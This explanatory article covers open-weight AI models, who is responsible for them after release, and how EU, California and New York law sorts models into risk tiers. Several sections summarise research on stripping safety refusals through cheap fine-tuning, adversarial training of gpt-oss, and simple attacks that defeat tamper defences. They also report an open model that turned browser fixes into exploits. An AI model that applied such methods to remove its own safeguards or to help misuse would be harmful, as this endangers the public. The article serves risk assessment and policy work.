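# Who answers for an open AI model: risk tiers, transparency duties and the division of responsibility between developers, modifiers and deployers

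## What is an open AI model, and who handles it after release?

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download. People who have the files can run the model on their own machines, train it further, share the altered version and build it into a product, all without the developer knowing. Rules for risky products usually start with the maker, but the developer of an open-weight model may have lost track of the model long before something goes wrong. By then, other people will have retrained it, hosted it for download and made it available to the public. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China are now working out what each party should be responsible for.

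Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. When Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI led the open field, about three months behind the best closed model. The leading American one was Amazon's Ergo, then two days old. Developers use such models heavily. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten busiest models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. (Customers who buy directly from a closed developer do not show up in that count, so it probably flatters the open side.)

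The argument over these models intensified in the autumn. In September, Anthropic, which sells closed models, published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to build more open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that a good deal of money is at stake in the dispute. According to Mozilla, Washington had already debated a ban and decided against it. Hedlin thinks a ban would be a mistake because Chinese models would still spread to other countries. If the models are going to circulate, somebody has to decide who is responsible for them.

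### Weights, and two ways of offering a model

A language model is a very large calculation. Its architecture sets the form of the calculation, and its weights are the numbers used in it. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned and most of what the developer paid for. *Ergo launch*, the entry for the Amazon model in TrustList's software directory, lists 1.1 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive, but running a model of that size takes expensive servers.

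A developer can sell the use of a model without giving out the weights. Customers send requests through a website, or from another program through an interface called an API, and the developer's servers run the model and return only the answer. Because every request passes through its servers, the developer can monitor for misuse. *Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. The developer can also correct a fault for all its customers at once. However, customers still get closed models to comply with requests the models should refuse, and a developer that sees the requests may not know what the answers are for.

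Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service, then released its weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on Hugging Face, the site where developers usually publish open models. During the twelve days before the release, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model or changed it for everyone. Since then, it has been able to withdraw or change only its own copy.

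### Open weights are rarely open source

Many people call these models "open source", a term from software, where it means that a programmer can read the source code, change it and share the result. Model weights are much harder to read than source code. A file of a trillion numbers does not show what data the developer used or how the training went, and nobody can rebuild the model from it.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. The definition describes an open-source AI system as one that anyone may study, modify, share, and use for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person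 to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, but must describe such data and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list every public or purchasable dataset and where to get it.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open software projects, has backed a different scheme. In *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), White, Osborne and colleagues separate two things that the word "open" tends to run together. Completeness concerns how many of the pieces a developer releases; openness concerns the licence on each piece. They list seventeen components and sort releases into three classes:

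| Class | What the developer releases |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and snapshots of the weights from during training |

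A release gets no class if its licence restricts use, however much the developer has published. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, is excluded for this reason, whereas GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, has a standard open-source licence and counts as open. The classes do not match the Open Source Initiative's test exactly. A Class III release includes no training code, so it would fail the test, while Class I requires the datasets themselves, which the test does not.

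Hardly any prominent model would meet the Open Source Initiative's requirements. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the required data information. A Swiss public consortium has published a national model with its weights, data and training code, but the models at the centre of the legal arguments offer little beyond open weights. People who build on these models can change them as they please but must rely on the developer's account of what went into them.

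### Fine-tuning, merging and compression

The most common way to change a released model is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of new examples. This changes the weights slightly, and with them the model's behavior. A hospital group might fine-tune a model on medical questions and answers; Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama model, was made this way. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, but Moonshot did that training in-house and on a scale few outsiders could afford.

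Merging combines the weights of two or more versions of a model with the same architecture, without new training. The simplest method averages each number with its counterpart. The original versions may come from people who have never been in contact. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, most often by storing each weight less precisely. TrustList lists Ergo in three sizes, from 2.22 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight down to 626 gigabytes at roughly four. Amazon made those versions itself, but anyone with the weights of an open model can do the same. The rounding changes the model slightly, even if nobody intended to change how it behaves.

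Any such derivative may have lost some of the original's safeguards, by design or by accident.

### One model, five pairs of hands

Suppose a company trains a language model called Heron and publishes the weights. A two-person firm fine-tunes it on letters between doctors and patients and calls the result Heron Clinic. A hosting site stores both versions. A chain of clinics downloads Heron Clinic and uses it to answer patients' messages. A patient then asks it about a prescription.

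The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil-society groups, mapped such chains after a workshop with GitHub, the code-sharing site. The resulting paper, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, also covers the suppliers of computing power and data upstream, and the app stores and social networks downstream. The Heron example involves only the actors in between.

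**The developer** has nearly all its power over a model before release. It knows the training data and can filter them, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tune a copy towards bad behaviour to learn how much damage others could do. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Once Heron is out, its developer can read forums, take bug reports and publish a better version, but it cannot see who is running the old one.

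**The modifier** has Heron's weights and documentation and knows its own letters well, but it does not know what data Heron was trained on before. It can test the model before and after fine-tuning, repair safeguards or add new ones, and withhold the result if the tests go badly. If it publishes Heron Clinic, it can no longer track the copies in circulation, just as the developer could not track copies of Heron.

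If **the host** runs Heron Clinic online for its customers, it can monitor their use and cut off an account. If it only stores the files, it can't see how the model is used after download, but it can still take a model down, hide it from search or require proper documentation. Srikumar and colleagues point out that the host's sanctions work through user accounts, so they are more effective against people who upload models than against those who download them. They also consider having hosts review documentation before accepting a model. That would slow down developers who publish frequent small revisions, and it might make the host less like a neutral platform and more like a publisher.

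**The deployer** is the first to see the model used with real people. The clinics can read the conversations and complaints. They can also block certain topics, have a nurse check replies or switch the system off immediately. This control is much of the appeal of open weights. When introducing Ergo, Amazon (2026) explained that its customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. But the clinics will struggle to tell whether a bad answer comes from Heron, the fine-tuning or their own settings.

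**The user**, here a patient, sees a reply on a screen and may not know that Heron exists. The patient can do little more than ignore the advice or complain.

In practice, one company may be developer, host and deployer at once, which is roughly how a closed model works, and a model may pass through several modifiers before anyone deploys it. The workshop did not fully settle who should do what. Its chart lists fifteen protective measures, and for seven of them it marks at least one actor's role as meriting exploration. Srikumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that in such chains, responsibilities can go unassigned because each actor has its own incentives and only a partial view.

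Deliberate misuse is a larger difficulty because duties on deployers do very little to stop it, although they can do a lot about carelessness where a legitimate business sits between the model and the public. A criminal who wants to use Heron for fraud doesn't need the clinics or the two-person firm. He can download the weights and run them at home, which makes him modifier, deployer and user at once. Any protection against deliberate misuse has to come from the developer before release, from the host while the files are still on its site, or from defences outside the chain, such as security checks at laboratories.

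### Why nobody can recall a release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) states that "open-weight AI models come with no undo button." A carmaker that finds a fault can write to the owners and offer a repair, but the developer of an open model has no list of owners. The files are exact copies that work without a connection to the developer, and anyone who has them can post them elsewhere. Deleting the original page makes the model harder to find but does not affect the copies people already have.

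*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as irreversible, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The claim carries some weight because the paper's co-author Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The paper adds that a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and that when many products are built on a few base models, one uncorrected flaw can appear in all of them.

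The largest models need so much computing power that, in Tse and colleagues' judgement, the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This limit on misuse will weaken as people compress models and hardware gets cheaper. A developer can also reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages, giving access to a few trusted partners or offering it only as a service before publishing the weights. This allows time to find problems, provided that nobody leaks the weights in the meantime.

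Permanence also benefits the clinics, because they can keep running Heron Clinic if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or loses interest. Customers of a closed model don't have that assurance.

### Risk tiers, transparency duties and liability

Lawmakers mostly use three tools: risk tiers, transparency duties and liability. Risk tiers sort models by the harm they might do, with heavier duties for the upper tiers. Because nobody can measure potential harm directly, many laws assign tiers by the amount of computing used in training. Transparency duties require someone to document a model or disclose facts about it. Heron's developer might have to tell modifiers about its training data and known weaknesses, and the clinics might have to tell patients that a machine is answering. Liability rules determine who pays when someone is harmed.

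Tiers and transparency duties belong to regulation. Companies owe regulatory duties before any harm has happened, and a public authority enforces them. If the law required Heron's developer to test the model and it did not, the authority could fine it even if no patient had been harmed. Liability, by contrast, arises once someone has been harmed. Suppose Heron Clinic tells the patient to double a dose and she ends up in hospital. She can claim compensation, but she will normally have to prove that she was injured and that the defendant's conduct or product caused the injury. Under many rules, she must also show that the defendant was at fault or the product was defective. A defendant that met every regulatory duty may still be liable. The prospect of being sued also influences how companies act before any harm occurs, because they and their insurers want to avoid paying compensation.

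Open models make both harder. A regulator has to name the responsible party in advance, without knowing who will modify Heron or why, and the developer may be in a country where the regulator cannot enforce its orders. The patient knows what went wrong, but the cause may lie in Heron, in the fine-tuning or in how the clinics set it up. The two people who did the fine-tuning may also have no money, or may have published under a false name.

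## What does modification do to a model's risk?

The two-person firm may unintentionally weaken Heron's safety training when it fine-tunes the model on letters between doctors and patients. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this effect on two models that initially refused almost every harmful request: Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through an API. They fine-tuned each model with one pass through ordinary public datasets of instructions and helpful answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests of kinds prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

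After training on the harmless Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other harmless datasets had similar effects. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite part of the old, or that practice at being helpful may weaken the habit of refusing, but they don't settle on either explanation. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better. The models complied with requests about malware and fraud more often than with most other harmful requests, so a modifier who checked only a few topics could easily miss the problem.

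Qi and colleagues deliberately broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training using ten training examples and less than 20 cents. This raised the model's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. The damage does not depend on how much computing the modifier uses, which is a problem for the EU's test because it uses compute to decide when a modifier takes on a developer's duties.

Both models are now three years old, so those percentages are not a reliable guide to current ones. But the basic effect has not gone away. Tse and colleagues still list the accidental loss of safeguards among the risks of open release.

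### What the refusals were covering

Safety training of this kind mostly teaches a model to decline. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what the model can still do once it stops declining. They compared intact and stripped versions of Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each version they took two measurements: its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions related to weapons and hacking, and the share of openly dangerous requests it agreed to answer. They then multiplied the two:

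*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate*

The "safety gap" is the difference between the stripped version's score and the intact version's.

On biology, the intact Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Stripping made little difference to accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If both of those models complied 95% of the time once stripped, their scores (compliance multiplied by accuracy) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Nearly all the intact models scored below 0.05, whatever their size, so a developer that tested only those versions would see almost no difference in score between a small model and a very large one. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

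The score is crude because it assumes that a model handles dangerous questions as well as harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge could overstate the danger. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from building a weapon. The study still shows that safety training had suppressed the knowledge in these models without removing it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

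A determined attacker might go beyond removing refusals and train the model to be better at causing harm. OpenAI tried this on its own open model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated the attack with OpenAI's own training methods.

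Training one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests cut its refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. A second version received further training in biology, with specialist data and a web browser. A third was trained on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" on its internal risk scale. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

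The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three internal tests. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It outscored human experts on written questions about biological threats but remained worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

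The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it stayed behind o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from misjudging time or giving up on promising approaches rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. That many attempts might suit someone searching open-source code for flaws but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

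According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the adversarially trained model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI assessed its own model against its own risk scale, and it wanted to release the model. It did acknowledge the study's weaknesses in print: the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues also gave rival open models no malicious training, so the study understates what a malicious modifier could do with those models and makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. The results describe a model from mid-2025, and all the tests would have to be repeated for a more capable base model.

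### Leaving the knowledge out

If removing a model's refusals exposes dangerous knowledge, a developer could try not to teach it that knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full dataset and others on a version filtered to remove documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter used only a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The other filter also used a small classifier to review some of the documents that the keywords flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

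The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, a step being one adjustment of the weights, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the leading alternative defences.

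But a model can use information it has never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An extra defence added after training helped against this, but no defence they tested withstood supplied passages combined with fine-tuning. The models were also small and deliberately uncompetitive, and the test was a proxy with known flaws. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers used cleaned-up subsets.

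OpenAI had less success with the milder measure of reducing training data on a subject rather than removing it. It cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that filtering training data works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, so there is some doubt about how much Moonshot achieved by cutting hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

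Defences added after training have a poor record. Their inventors often report that they survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that the best last only several hundred when other researchers test them. Some attackers may not need fine-tuning at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested well-known ways around a model's refusals on models whose defences were meant to stop retraining. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case.

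Even 10,000 steps is a modest obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues' own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the work expensive and tedious. They list sixteen open problems:

| Area | What researchers do not yet know |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter well at scale and across languages; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text |
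| Training methods | How to make a model forget something for good; how to give it false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it using harmful information it looks up |
| Evaluation | How to build rigorous tests; which modifications represent the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether users could reconstruct the parts of a model a developer holds back; how to make such partial access fast and cheap; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
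| Tracing | How to make a model's identifying marks survive modification; how to work out its ancestry at scale; whether developers can practically prove how they trained it |

### Testing the version that people will use

A safety test examines one set of weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model can pass its evaluation and still have derivatives that would fail, and that there is no mechanism for testing those derivatives before use. Each further modification can widen the difference between the model that was tested and the one in use. If someone fine-tunes Heron Clinic again for a pharmacy, the result is two modifications removed from the Heron model that was originally tested.

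The same paper contrasts this with closed models, whose providers can detect and cancel a hostile fine-tuning job. But detection is not certain. Qi and colleagues' attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo passed through OpenAI's own service without, as far as the researchers knew, triggering any of its checks. OpenAI could still have switched off the resulting models, which the developer of an open model could not do.

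*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones. Testing whether the released version refuses harmful requests is informative if users can only reach the model through the developer's servers, but users of an open model may already have removed that safeguard. The paper proposes four criteria for "proportional evaluation" and checks 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

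Casper and colleagues found much the same when they read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025. Six mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, but only the gpt-oss documents reported testing how the models behave after tampering. Developers may do more than they publish, and the two reviews are not fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both. Still, a modifier choosing a base model in that period could seldom have learned from the documentation how well the model's safeguards would withstand modification.

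### Marginal risk

Releasing a model whose safeguards can be removed does not necessarily make the world more dangerous, because the modified model may offer nothing that a search engine or an older open model doesn't. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call any added danger "marginal risk" and set out six steps for assessing it. An analyst should first say who the attackers are and what they would do, then how much of this already happens without open models, and what defences exist. The analyst should then give the evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the assessment.

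Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The gaps did not make those studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. In the first of two worked examples, finding flaws in software, the marginal risk looked low because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence yet of criminals succeeding with open ones. In the second, fake sexual images of real people, the marginal risk was considerable. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the result, and victims had already come forward.

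The first of those verdicts, from February 2024, rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions now look much weaker, particularly for small organisations that are slow to install updates.

The method can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it scores no more than three points above the best open model on some test of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the best open model could score thirty points higher than at the start without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warned that a series of releases could carry open models to high or critical levels without any one of them making a clear jump. They advised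 developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The gpt-oss results already hinted at this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that other open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Each new open model adds little to what is already available, partly because existing models already perform so well.

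Defenders of the marginal approach can fairly answer that if a rival has already released an equivalent model, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm. Measuring each release against the open models of a fixed date would show the drift, but a developer that stopped alone would hardly slow it. The accumulation argument therefore supports rules that cover many developers more strongly than it counts against any one release. Tse and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that developers should set more conservative capability thresholds for further scrutiny of open models, because so few controls remain after release.

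### The gap with closed models, and real misuse

How quickly the baseline moves depends partly on how closely open models follow closed ones. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, as Hedlin reports. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on a broader index of ability. Raschka estimated a lag of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. All three estimated lags are short, but they come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap is closing.

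AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If the estimated lag held for those jumps, open models would have caught up with the two models between August and November.

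There is at least one sign that open models have become useful for serious attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Researchers carried out this demonstration, and it does not show whether criminals have done the same.

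The clearest evidence of actual harm still comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People fine-tune and share these models for that purpose, so the modification is itself part of the offence. There is less evidence of harm from modified text models. Researchers have found versions trained for malicious tasks and thousands more with their safeguards disabled, but the number of models is a poor indicator of how many people use them, or for what.

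Even a confirmed attack with an open model would not prove that the model's openness made the attack possible, since the attacker might have succeeded with a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that users can also get closed models to behave harmfully, and they consider it unclear how much more risk open models add. Such an attack also would not prove that anyone had modified the model, since the original gpt-oss never refused a hacking exercise in OpenAI's tests.

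## How are models sorted into risk tiers, and should openness change the tier?

Under the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, publishing a model's weights does not move the model into a higher risk tier. Both laws sort models first by the amount of computing used to train them. Regulators can also sort models by what they can do in tests, what people use them for, or how large the developer is, and most regimes combine several of these. Tse and colleagues think openness should count too, with an open model crossing a risk threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

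### Training compute

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The EU AI Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties.

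California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the policy database AGORA). New York will use the same threshold from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

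*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Suppose that Heron has 70 billion parameters and that its developer trained it on 7 trillion tokens:

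*6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

| Tier | Line | Where Heron falls |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Above, by a factor of 29 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Below, at 29% of the line |
| California, and New York from 2027, frontier model | 10²⁶ | Below, at 3% of the line |

The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not change any of these results. Heron would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold.

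The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large open models use only a small part of theirs at a time. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them for each token, and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. Putting the full trillion into the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to exceed California's threshold. Using only the 50 billion active parameters gives a much more accurate estimate of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

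A developer can avoid the problem by calculating training compute from hardware use instead, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At the speed and utilisation that the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, training Heron would take about 1.65 million chip-hours. Outsiders can count the parameters in Heron's published file, but they must rely on the developer's figures for tokens and chip-hours.

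Compute is appealing as a measure because it is one number that developers can work out early. They have to reserve computing before a large training run, so they know which tier to expect before the model exists. Compute reflects both the amount of training data and the size of the model. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight small models to help it choose the 10²³ threshold. A language model with 600 million parameters came out above the threshold and one with 3.8 billion came out below it, because the smaller model had trained on about eleven times as much text.

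### The developer's size and the model's use

SB 53 also takes a developer's revenue into account. All developers of frontier models must make some basic disclosures, but the heavier duties apply only to those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Revenue only matters once a model has passed the compute line, so even a very rich developer would have no duties under SB 53 for Heron.

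A revenue test spares small firms paperwork and is easy to check. It fits open models less well, because a developer that gives its main product away may have plenty of investors' money but few sales. New York's original law would have covered such a company because it measured size by spending, with thresholds of more than $5 million of computing on a single frontier model and more than $100 million overall. The amended law uses California's revenue figure instead. California's legislature acknowledged the test's general weakness in the text of SB 53, where it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

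Tiers based on use apply to finished systems more than to models. The AI Act bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and imposes transparency duties on certain others. A clinic that uses Heron Clinic to book appointments and one that uses it to decide who needs urgent care could face different rules, although both run the same weights. This makes sense for the clinics, which know how they use the model, but Heron's developer cannot know how others use it, and someone using it for fraud will not disclose that.

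### Where compute misleads

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger "teacher", and the smaller model picks up some of the teacher's ability with much less compute.

Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generated 500 billion of Heron's 7 trillion training tokens. This took about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the text is not publicly accessible, Heron's developer has to count that compute, which brings Heron's total to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the systemic-risk threshold. But the Commission's guidelines let the developer leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the threshold.

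New York's original law also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislature removed that clause in the March 2026 amendments, and California's definition has no equivalent.

Reasoning training causes a similar difficulty. A developer has a model attempt many problems, often at length, and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Both the EU and California count this computing, but an operation used this way may improve a model's mathematics or programming far more than one used on ordinary text. Users can also improve the answers by letting the finished model work longer on each question, and none of that computing counts as training. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) was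 citing distillation, reinforcement learning and greater efficiency as reasons why compute thresholds were losing their value.

A compute threshold can also overstate a model's danger. It would put O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models in the same tier, even though only the unfiltered ones had learned the dangerous biology.

A fixed threshold can also become outdated. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher systemic-risk threshold to spare local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed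 to changing it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the 27 July 2026 version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

Raising the threshold would relieve developers whose models are large but unremarkable. It would also miss even more of the small models that are unusually capable, which are the ones the largest number of people can afford to run at home.

### Capability in the law

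Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission, acting on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, can also place a model below that threshold in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Heron's developer therefore cannot assume that 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP keeps the model out of the tier.

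A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. The European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. This rule also applies to closed models, but it is particularly apt for open ones because their users can remove the safeguards. Openness does not exempt a model from the tier either. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the documentation exemptions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk.

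The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. This keeps the tier small, but it is a strange way to measure danger. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's network this year may be far behind the most advanced models in two years, but it will still have that ability, and the hospital may still be running the same software.

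California lets companies set their own capability thresholds. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The public can compare these frameworks, but nothing requires companies to set the same thresholds.

### A lower threshold for open models

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published Tse and colleagues' framework in 2026. It is meant for open models near the current frontier and judges them on four dimensions:

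| Dimension | What it covers | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs, for whom and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, and the developer cannot enforce limits |
| Threat source | The people, mistakes or model behaviour that could set off harm | More people can obtain the model and alter it |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards | Assessors must ask what a well-resourced modifier could get out of it |
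| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders can adapt the model too |
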